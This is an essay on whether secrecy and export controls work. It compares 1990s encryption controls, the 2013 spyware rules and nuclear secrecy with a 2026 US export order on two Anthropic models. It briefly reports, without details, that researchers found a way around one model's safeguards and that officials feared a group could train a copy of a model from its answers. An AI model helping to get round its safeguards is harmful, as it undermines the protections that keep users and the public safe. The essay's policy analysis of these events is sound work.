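In both attacks, the browser had requested strong encryption and the server could usually have provided it, but an attacker could make them use a weak option that neither would otherwise have used. Adrian and colleagues point out that the original key sizes were meant to be breakable only by the NSA, but two decades of better computers and mathematics gave others the same ability. Removing the weak option was much harder than changing the law, because thousands of companies had to update software that still appeared to work. The attacks show that connections were vulnerable,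 but they aren't evidence of actual theft, because researchers reported the flaws before criminals were known to have used them.

### What the controls achieved

The controls were more effective than the story of PGP suggests. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, write that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. Americans could legally use any encryption within the United States, but a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Developing a stronger version for the domestic market would have cost more and reminded foreign customers that theirs was weaker. Companies therefore often sold the weak version to everyone, or left encryption out.

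A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA also acknowledged that the controls might have discouraged American companies from improving their products' security. *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a report by GILC, a coalition of civil-liberties groups, called export controls "the most powerful obstacle" to the spread of encryption. Both sides of the debate over whether the controls were justified thus agreed that they had an effect. How much useful intelligence the delay brought is unknown, because most of the evidence is secret.

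In a 2024 talk, Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, argued that the end of the controls had helped bring about mass surveillance by companies. She said online commerce and corporate databases could not have grown so much without strong encryption. Bernstein replied in *The sins of the 90s* (2024), on the cr.yp.to blog, that both had grown rapidly while the controls were in force. Amazon's revenue rose from about $16 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999. In 1999, by his account, 95 per cent of SSL connections were limited to 512-bit RSA. Credit agencies and marketing companies had compiled computer files on people since the 1960s.

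Bernstein's figures are a good reason to doubt that keeping the controls would have prevented corporate surveillance. They also weaken a common argument from his side in the 1990s, that export controls would devastate online commerce. John Gilmore, a co-founder of EFF, was more modest about the victory. He told Reason magazine that the campaigners had won the right to publish strong encryption and put it in popular software, but had not got companies to build it in.

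DES also complicates the story, because the NSA kept a secret successfully and users benefited. IBM designed the cipher in the early 1970s, and the agency advised on it privately. The final version had a short key, and its substitution tables, which do much of the scrambling, had changed without a public explanation. Critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them. In 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, an attack that compares how a cipher scrambles pairs of messages with a chosen difference between them. DES proved unusually resistant to it. Don Coppersmith, one of the cipher's designers, explained in 1994 that IBM had known of the method twenty years earlier and had designed the tables to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA, the company had kept the method secret.

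It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the NSA and how much from IBM. The cr.yp.to blog still accuses both of making DES weak enough for the NSA to break. The charge fits the 56-bit key, even if the tables were strong. A cipher that resisted shortcuts but had a short key would have suited an agency with more computers than anyone else.

IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis, a method of breaking ciphers, secret for about sixteen years, at a time when few people outside IBM and the intelligence agencies studied ciphers. The secrecy protected DES, since attackers could not look for a weakness they did not know about. But it also kept the method from designers of other ciphers, some of whom built systems that it later broke. Until 1990, hardly anyone outside could have counted this as a case of successful secrecy, because they did not know there was a secret.

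### Why the controls could not last

A working encryption program is small. PGP fitted on a floppy disk, and protesters printed shorter ciphers on T-shirts. Once a copy had left the country, anyone could duplicate it and run it on an ordinary computer. Unlike a nuclear bomb, which needs enriched uranium, encryption needs no scarce material, so the government had nothing else to restrict.

Stopping every copy at the border would not have been enough either, because foreigners could write their own encryption software. Besides the Swiss IDEA, Hoffman and colleagues list strong ciphers from Canada and Japan. The mathematics had been in public journals since the late 1970s, and the government had already failed to control those journals. American export rules could delay foreign programmers only by denying them a convenient product.

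That is also why the controls held longest in mass-market software. A browser or an operating system is much larger than a cipher, and in the 1990s American companies made most of the popular ones. The government had some leverage over these companies because they could not afford to lose their foreign sales. That leverage weakened as foreign competitors grew and as programmers in many countries began to write free software together. If an American group published an operating system without encryption, a programmer elsewhere could add it.

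Finally, the controls failed because most users wanted encryption to protect their own data from thieves and spies, and that need grew as banks and shops moved online. Encryption can also protect criminals, and in 1994 the NSA's general counsel cited a man who had used PGP to hide evidence of child abuse. Like the withholding of GPT-2, the controls mostly affected people without the skill or determination to get around them. But in the case of encryption, these were mainly ordinary customers, who went without protection, while a spy or a drug trafficker could download PGP.

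## The 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models: the encryption comparison tested

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two AI models that customers use over the internet. It withdrew the controls 18 days later. Critics compared them with the controls on encryption, most of which the government dropped in 2000. The comparison is useful for understanding how officials can misuse such a power, but it is a poor guide to whether controls on these models can work.

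### Eighteen days in June

Ten days before the order, President Trump set up a voluntary scheme for AI developers. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the scheme gives government agencies 30 days to examine a company's most advanced models before their public release. American and British officials reviewed Fable 5 before Anthropic released it on 9 June.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it shut off both models for everyone and kept its other models available.

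On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 stayed offline, so for a few days the only version anyone could use was the one with fewer safeguards. This makes some sense because the government knew who the users of Mythos 5 were.

The same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government had asked for this limit. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step and expected a wider release within weeks.

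Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). According to the Tunisian technology site Noqta, Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if "circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments.

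### The legal grounds

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has often sent such letters to American exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China. The department does not publish the letters.

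*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes two legal grounds for the controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

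Both grounds stretched the existing rules. An earlier rule, which the Biden administration wrote in January 2025 and the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered model weights, which Anthropic's customers never receive. The department treated a customer's remote use of the model as an export, although in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that remote use of software is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power. The regulation on military intelligence applies only to particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country.

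The letter applied to foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. If an engineer in California shows controlled technical information to a Chinese colleague at the next desk, American law can treat this as an export to China. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the June order treats using a model as equivalent to receiving such information. It is uncertain whether existing law supports this.

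Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argued that no export category covers access to a cloud-hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. No judge decided the question, because Legion dropped the case a week after the government withdrew the order, as Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*.

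### What alarmed the government

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor.

The two sides disagree about how serious this was and how Anthropic responded. The White House called the controls a last resort. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the weakness (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Fox Business). Anthropic says officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum without technical details and never genuinely asked it to cooperate.

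In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's research. Only one flaw came with a demonstration of how to exploit it, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce that demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had shown the research, concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity.

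The order may have had another reason. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might use its answers to train a copy. The report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the matter. If officials were worried only about Amazon's finding, blocking Fable 5 achieved little, because attackers could turn to other models. The fear of China copying Mythos would be a better reason for export controls, since no other model had its full abilities.

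### From PGP to Mythos

EFF, which had challenged the encryption controls in court, argued that the June order raised the same constitutional concerns. Its lawsuits had helped establish that "code is speech", and it said people need access to good software tools to speak freely. EFF accepted that AI models raise new questions and that real dangers might justify limited rules. TechCrunch drew a longer historical comparison, from PGP through the spyware rules of the 2010s to Mythos.

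In 2018, Brundage and colleagues recommended borrowing practices for AI from fields with more mature ways of handling dual-use concerns, such as computer security. Brundage's co-authors included Peter Eckersley of EFF and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive.

Security experts made a more practical objection. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook now at the security company Corridor, organised an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. The signatories argued that the order had taken the best models from defenders, and that other models, including Chinese ones, had the ability that worried the White House. The letter had more than 40 signatures within two days, and SC Media later reported more than 100. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said Fable 5 could show that a flaw was real, which helps defenders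 understand and repair it.

Those two claims are in tension, because if other models can do the same work, defenders can use them too and lose little when the government blocks Fable 5. The signatories could reply that Fable 5 was better at other things, such as writing the repair. Their argument is also weaker for Mythos 5, because Stamos himself said only the Mythos models could turn such findings into fully automated attacks.

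### The spyware rules of 2013

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries, including the United States, Japan, Russia and most of Europe, but not China. Its members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control, and each country writes the lists into its own law. In December 2013, the members added tools for "intrusion software", meaning software that gets past a computer's defences to take data or change how a program runs. Companies such as Hacking Team in Italy had sold spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents.

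The members tried to spare ordinary researchers by leaving the intrusion software itself off the list. They controlled the systems that create, deliver or command it, and the technical information for developing it. But defenders need many of the same systems and much of the same information. A company that tests a client's security by breaking in may use a tool that delivers exploits. A researcher who reports a flaw often has to explain how an attacker would use it, and that explanation could count as information for developing intrusion software.

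When the Commerce Department proposed American rules in May 2015, researchers objected that they might need a licence to warn a foreign software maker about a flaw in its own product. Even a conversation with a foreign colleague in the same office could be a deemed export. Google estimated that it might need tens of thousands of licences. Attackers can exploit a flaw within days, so a warning that waits for a licence may come too late. Also in 2015, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because it was difficult to get licences in time.

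The department abandoned its draft and went back to negotiate. In December 2017, the Wassenaar members exempted information that people share to report flaws or respond to attacks. Moussouris, who later reviewed Amazon's research, had advised the American negotiators. The United States issued narrower rules in 2021, with a broad exception for security work.

These rules are a closer comparison for Mythos than the encryption controls, because the Wassenaar countries were also trying to control tools that both attackers and defenders use to break into computers. The Commerce Department repeated their mistake in June, when its letter covered all foreigners and so cut off security teams that work across borders, including Anthropic's own staff.

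| | Encryption controls | Intrusion-software rules | June 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they covered | Encryption products and code | Tools and information for making and running spyware | Use of two hosted models |
| Who needed a licence | Any exporter | Any exporter | Anthropic |
| Could the public read the rules? | Yes, but officials had wide discretion | Yes, and Americans could comment on the draft | No |
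| Could the supplier end use after release? | No | Rarely, once a customer had a copy | Yes, within hours |
| How the dispute ended | Officials relaxed the rules after lawsuits and commercial pressure | Members exempted much defensive work after four years | Officials withdrew the order in return for commitments |

### Is a hosted model speech?

Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of a cipher he had written. The appeals judges who sided with him in 1999 reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. Anthropic had not published any code. It sold access to a model and kept the weights private, so the June order did not stop anyone from publishing source code.

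The order might still have restricted speech in another way. Fable 5's answers are mostly text, and a court might find that users have a right to receive them, or might protect a developer's choices in training a model to answer in a certain way. The weights are a harder case because they are billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can read them as a programmer reads code. A researcher who wanted to publish weights would be in a position more like Bernstein's, but a court would first have to decide whether the weights count as expression.

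Even a ruling that a model is speech would not necessarily defeat export controls. In 2001, another federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges reasoned that the government could regulate what the program did as long as it was not targeting the program's ideas. A government lawyer could make the same argument about a model that writes attacks.

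Encryption protects the person who uses it, and though it can hide a crime, it does not break into anything. Mythos 5 can both repair software and attack it, which gives the government a reason to restrict it that did not apply to PGP. Many people who accept that the encryption controls were wrong could therefore still support a narrow control on Mythos 5.

### A model with an off switch

The encryption controls failed largely because nobody could recall a program once someone had copied it. Anthropic, by contrast, ended hundreds of millions of people's access to Fable 5 in an evening. The spread of PGP is therefore the part of the encryption history that applies least to the June order, and a poor reason to think the order was bound to fail.

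The comparison with 1990s encryption controls fits better on one point, the order's failure to separate foreigners from Americans. In the 1990s, companies often sold Americans the same weak encryption they sold foreigners, and in 2026 Americans lost Fable 5 along with everyone else. Anthropic could in time have built a system to check nationality, but it would have had to collect identity documents from a very large number of people.

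The supply of substitutes also matters. By 1999, foreign companies sold hundreds of encryption products, many as good as the American ones. In June 2026, attackers had substitutes for the ability described in Amazon's report, but not for everything Mythos 5 could do. However, Anthropic had already limited Mythos 5 to vetted organisations. Unless the China-linked group had gained access, the export controls mainly took the model away from those organisations, which were using it for defence.

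Both governments' controls also left the products changed. To make Fable 5 available again, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time but interferes more often with ordinary programming work. The weak encryption of the 1990s stayed in web servers for decades because thousands of companies had to remove it separately. Anthropic can adjust its filter for everyone at once, so the interference should be easier to undo.

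### Secret criteria, and a company out of favour

Hoefer distinguishes two ways to decide when a model needs controls. Officials can restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary could already do, which is called marginal risk. Or they can restrict any model that has a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. The munitions rules on encryption took the second approach. In June nobody outside the government could tell which approach the government was taking. The Commerce Department has a testing centre for AI models, but it had not published which test results would lead to which restrictions.

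Without a published standard, a company cannot know in advance what it must do, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat companies alike. EFF objected that other models with similar abilities faced only the voluntary scheme. The encryption rules at least applied equally to every exporter, and the government let a panel with access to secret evidence review them. The 2026 controls ended before any comparable panel could examine the evidence.

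There was also reason to suspect that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic sued. Judge Rita Lin called the government's evidence "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She concluded that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", as quoted in Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026).

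In September, however, a divided federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon was justified in excluding Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, explain that the two courts dealt with separate designations, so the Pentagon can still remove the company's products from its own systems. Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider in October, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

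Neither court ruled on the June export controls, which came from a different department. Lin's findings show that parts of the administration had punished Anthropic before, but not that Lutnick meant to. Punishment is a less likely motive because he lifted the controls within three weeks and the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. However, only Anthropic received an order.

A company in this position may not want to challenge the government in court. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors would worry about a government able to turn off its models. Anthropic criticised the order on the first day, but when Legion sued, Anthropic said it was grateful to the administration for working on a solution. Bernstein, by contrast, was a graduate student with no export business to protect. If developers depend on the government's goodwill,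 their customers may have to bring the test cases, and Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* shows how hard that can be. Legion said that every day without Fable 5 threatened its survival, and it had little reason to continue the suit once it had the model back.

### The case for the government

The government had grounds for concern. Anthropic had released Fable 5 less than three weeks after writing that no company had strong enough safeguards for such a model. When a respected company then reported a way around the safeguards, officials could reasonably want to pause and investigate. Mayer Brown doubted the legal theory but thought the public evidence supported the concern that foreign military intelligence services would want the models.

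Hoefer adds that a government cannot take back an ability once it has spread, so it may have to act before it has proof. This argument is strongest for open weights. With a hosted model, officials can wait for better evidence and still cut off access later. Waiting a week still carries some risk, because they cannot recover what users have already taken from the model, such as a working attack or enough answers to train a copy. But it is much safer than waiting after someone has published the weights.

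The main advantage of Lutnick's letter was speed. The Wassenaar countries took four years to correct their rules, and a leading AI model would be long out of date by then. Anthropic also agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a law that required clear procedures and technical evidence. An emergency order could meet much of that demand if it expired after a week or two unless the department gave its reasons to an independent reviewer. Lutnick never published his letter, even though it seriously restricted a widely used product.

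### The November rule

On 15 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule on remote access to chips rather than models. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will rent more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The department controls the sale of the chips, which are physical goods, according to how the buyer will use them, and so avoids claiming that remote use is itself an export.

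The rule also formally repeals the Biden administration's control on model weights, as the law firm Holland & Knight notes in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule contains no general test for when a hosted model needs an export licence, but the department published it and will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

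## Nuclear secrecy: what kept the bomb from spreading

Unlike encryption, a nuclear bomb needs a scarce material, plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes a large industrial plant. Since the 1940s the United States has tried to control these materials and to keep secret how to build a bomb. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. The control of materials might explain this just as well as secrecy does, though people who want to restrict AI models or research sometimes give secrecy part of the credit.

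### Szilard's campaign

Physicists began keeping nuclear secrets before governments did. In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany for Britain, realised that if one neutron could make an atomic nucleus emit two more, the process might repeat and release enormous energy. He patented this chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries.

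According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien and thought Szilard's idea for a chain reaction was unworkable. They were right about the reactions he had in mind, none of which involved splitting the nucleus. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, calls Szilard half crank and half visionary and sees no good reason for anyone in 1934 to have expected his idea to work.

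In December 1938, chemists in Berlin split uranium with neutrons. Szilard, by then in New York, urged physicists at Columbia University to keep their work on fission secret. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, replied "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi wanted to play down a remote possibility, while Szilard wanted to assume the danger was real and prepare for it.

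A chain reaction was possible only if each fission released more than one neutron on average. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was working on the question, and said he would cable if physicists in New York agreed to limit publication. Weeks passed without a cable, and when Fermi wrote to him, he did not mention secrecy. The French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

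Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing. They sent their results to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, but soon asked the journal to delay publication. At the end of March, the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan he and Szilard had drafted. Physicists would still submit papers to journals, which would record who had made each discovery first but wait to print the papers. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr agreed to it, although he doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion.

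Joliot-Curie refused to withhold his results because he believed in open science and feared losing credit and research money if someone else published first. His group doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees with little standing. They also expected copies of the papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union, and American press releases made them think the main facts were already leaking out. On 22 April *Nature* published their estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons (the true average is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

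As with GPT-2 eighty years later, one refusal was enough to defeat the plan.

When war broke out in September, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but the Americans carried on. In the spring of 1940 Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. A few weeks later the *Physical Review* printed a letter in which two Berkeley physicists described the first step of the same process without noticing its connection with fission.

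Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a voluntary review. Journal editors sent him papers on fission, and his committee approved the harmless ones for publication and circulated the rest among a few researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any government involvement. When Glenn Seaborg's group at the University of California discovered plutonium that December, it sent letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details did not appear until after the war (Inference, 2021).

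Breit succeeded partly because Germany was defeating France at the time. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed any such plan six months earlier. American physics was also easy to supervise, since nearly every important paper went through one journal editor.

### The withheld graphite measurement

The best-known success of this censorship concerns graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite and heavy water, which was very scarce. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it was very low. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but he agreed after George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked too.

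In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe got a much higher figure than Fermi's. The German programme gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Mark and Scher (2025) quote a similar account in *Governing AI R&D* when they argue for controls on AI research.

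Park, Herzele and Koeth dispute this story in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024), where they recalculate the wartime measurements with modern data. Neutron absorption is given in millibarns, a unit for the size of the target that a nucleus presents to a neutron. Graphite contains traces of boron and other impurities, which absorb far more neutrons than carbon does.

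| Material | Absorption, corrected (millibarns) | Impurities, as the equivalent amount of boron (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | 0 |
| American graphite for the first reactor, late 1942 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Ordinary American graphite | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| German graphite that Bothe tested | 7.7 | 6.6 |

Bothe overestimated how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. He burned some of his graphite and measured the ash to find out how much of the absorption came from impurities, but much of the boron had escaped in the burning. He therefore attributed too much of the absorption to the carbon, which he put at 7.5 millibarns. A colleague had calculated that a chain reaction would fail above 7.8. However, Bothe was right that the graphite was unsuitable, and it was probably the purest that German industry made in quantity.

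American scientists made similar mistakes. Fermi was also puzzled by missing boron in an ash test that same month. His withheld figure of 3.0 was close to the truth, but a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9, so Park and colleagues think errors in his first measurement happened to cancel the effect of the impurities. The Americans succeeded with graphite because they found unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania to make it from. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940 and needed its own coke for steel.

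The Germans would also have learned little from Fermi's figure. Werner Heisenberg had predicted a value of 3.0 in 1939, and another German physicist found the boron a few months after Bothe's test. When the German army reviewed the programme in February 1942, it knew about the boron but considered purer carbon practically impossible to produce.

This makes it unlikely that keeping the measurement secret prevented Germany from building a reactor. The secrecy might still have caused some delay, because a published American figure could have led Bothe to suspect impurities at once. It may also have misled allied scientists in Britain, who, Weart reports, followed the French in preferring heavy water and considered carbon an unlikely choice.

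### Secret from the moment of creation

Wellerstein told Grace that the physicists' self-censorship gradually became government secrecy, first under civilian scientists and then under the army, which took over the bomb programme (the Manhattan Project) in late 1942. The people who set up the early system thought it would be temporary. Even military planners expected most of the secrecy to end shortly after the war.

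On 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, a detailed account of the Manhattan Project. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, which draws on Wellerstein's *Restricted Data*, officials thought the public of a democracy should know about such a weapon, and they expected the Soviet Union to learn most of the report's contents anyway. They also wanted to show tens of thousands of former employees which subjects they could discuss.

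General Leslie Groves, the project's director, thought the technical details were the secrets worth keeping. His critics believed that even a general outline would save a rival time, and the historian Michael Gordin considers them more right than wrong. The Soviet programme used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for thousands of new engineers. Readers could also guess from what it left out which methods had probably failed.

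In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress gave a new Atomic Energy Commission power over "restricted data". *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) calls this a new and sweeping category. Most government secrets begin when an official decides to classify a document, but information about the design of nuclear weapons is "born secret", so the law restricts it from the moment someone creates it. The rule can apply to a private citizen who works out a design without ever seeing a government file.

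### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project throughout this period. The two most important were the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, both of whom acted mainly from political conviction. Hall was 19 when he offered to help, and he said he wanted to protect the Soviet Union from blackmail by a country that had the bomb.

The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of enriched uranium into another. The Nagasaki bomb used explosives to compress plutonium, which is easier to produce than enriched uranium but requires a more difficult bomb design. Soviet intelligence received the plutonium design from two separate spies, so the Soviet programme's leaders could be fairly confident it was not a trick. They copied it for the first Soviet test, in August 1949.

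The theft also weakened the control of materials. The United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's high-quality uranium ore. The Soviet Union's poorer ore was good enough to make plutonium, but extracting enriched uranium from it would have been slower and more expensive. By stealing a design that used plutonium, the Soviet Union got around its shortage of high-quality ore.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that spying probably sped up the Soviet bomb, but that the Soviet Union could have built one within a few years without it. Even perfect secrecy would therefore have extended the four-year American monopoly by only a few years.

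### The Nth Country Experiment

By the 1960s, American officials worried less about the Soviet Union than about which countries would get the bomb next. In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested how far such countries could get using public information. The results appear in two heavily censored reports that the National Security Archive (2025) published.

The laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb for an imaginary small country. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists worked only from unclassified publications, though the laboratory let them use its computers. They had to put every question to their supervisors in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression.

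They chose a plutonium bomb because they found it a more interesting problem than a uranium one, which they thought they could have designed much sooner. They finished the design in about three years of part-time work. Nobody built the bomb, but a weapons designer at Livermore told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima. It would have been too big for a missile but small enough for an aeroplane or a truck.

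Dobson and Selden had a great advantage over the scientists of the Manhattan Project because they knew that a bomb was possible. They could also read twenty years of published work on explosives and reactors. The laboratory's staff ranked them in the top quarter of Americans with a physics doctorate, so other physicists might not have managed the design. A design on paper also doesn't provide the practical skill needed to make the parts.

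The reports also estimate that, to make its plutonium, the imaginary country would need a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, and then about $10 million a year for uranium and several hundred staff. The design had taken about three person-years.

### The Progressive case

In 1979 a small magazine, The Progressive, planned to publish Howard Morland's article "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". Morland had no access to classified files and relied on public sources and interviews. The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop publication.

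American courts almost never allow such an order, which lawyers call a prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. That case's test requires the government to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The Wisconsin judge found that the article met the test. He reasoned that a hydrogen bomb could destroy people's right to life, and with it their right to free speech.

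While the magazine was appealing, a newspaper published a letter with much the same information, and the government dropped the case. The Supreme Court has therefore never decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. Mark and Scher describe the magazine's case as the only one in which a court has directly addressed the rule.

The government had failed to keep the information from the public, but few readers could have used it. A hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, so a builder would first have needed plutonium or enriched uranium. Dobson and Selden had also concluded that nobody could design a credible hydrogen bomb without a test explosion.

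### How much secrecy achieved

The National Security Archive calls access to plutonium and enriched uranium the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. The Nth Country Experiment supports this. A government that can pay for a reactor and several hundred staff can also hire three physicists to design a bomb, so keeping the design secret would delay it by a few years at most.

Secrecy about how to produce the materials probably did more than secrecy about the bomb's design. Most of the Manhattan Project's effort went into producing them, and Soviet spies stole plant designs and uranium separation methods as well as the bomb's design. A country that has to invent these processes itself will waste time and money on methods that don't work. Keeping production methods secret and controlling the ore each made the other more effective.

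Politics also mattered. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Many countries that could have afforded them chose not to build them, and most joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which prohibits them from doing so. Mark and Scher suggest that the born-secret rule may have contributed indirectly to the small number of nuclear states. That may be true, but the number would probably have been small without the rule, as long as fissile material was scarce and the treaty was in force.

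### What secrecy cost

In September 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had overseen America's wartime research, warned President Truman that the government could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists. He wanted the two countries to exchange scientific knowledge and eventually put the bomb under international control. He thought the real secrets were the details of construction and manufacture, which such an exchange would not have revealed.

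The United States formally proposed international control in 1946, in the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Researchers whose work Hatz reviews list excessive secrecy and growing hostility between the two countries among the reasons support for the plan collapsed. They also argue that secrecy harms deliberation inside a government and the trust it needs to reach agreements with other governments.

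Secrecy also protected officials from scrutiny. Groves feared that uncontrolled leaks after the war could start a dispute among scientists that would reach Congress. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, the project's leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight at home than about preventing espionage. A discussion of Wellerstein's book on RJISSF, an international security forum, mentions research on a more serious abuse, the suppression of information about how nuclear accidents harmed people and the environment.

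Citizens have few ways to challenge this kind of secrecy. The Energy Department still censors the list of public works that Dobson and Selden read. It has a reason to, since the list would tell a bomb-maker which of thousands of publications are useful, but outsiders cannot check how much danger releasing it would add. Courts seldom help, because prosecuting a leak can reveal more secrets in open court, and officials often prefer to discipline the leaker privately.

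### Uranium, chips and weights

The control of nuclear materials offers little guidance on how to guard an AI model's weights. Someone who steals a bomb design still has to obtain plutonium to build the bomb, whereas stolen weights are the finished product and can be copied at almost no cost.

Advanced chips are a closer counterpart to uranium. They are physical objects, only a few companies can make the best ones, and a developer needs many of them to train a leading model. Hatz describes several proposals to control them, including "Chips for Peace", under which countries would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI and deny chips to states outside the agreement. Baker, a researcher she cites, thinks inspectors could verify an AI treaty about as well as nuclear ones if they focused on chips.

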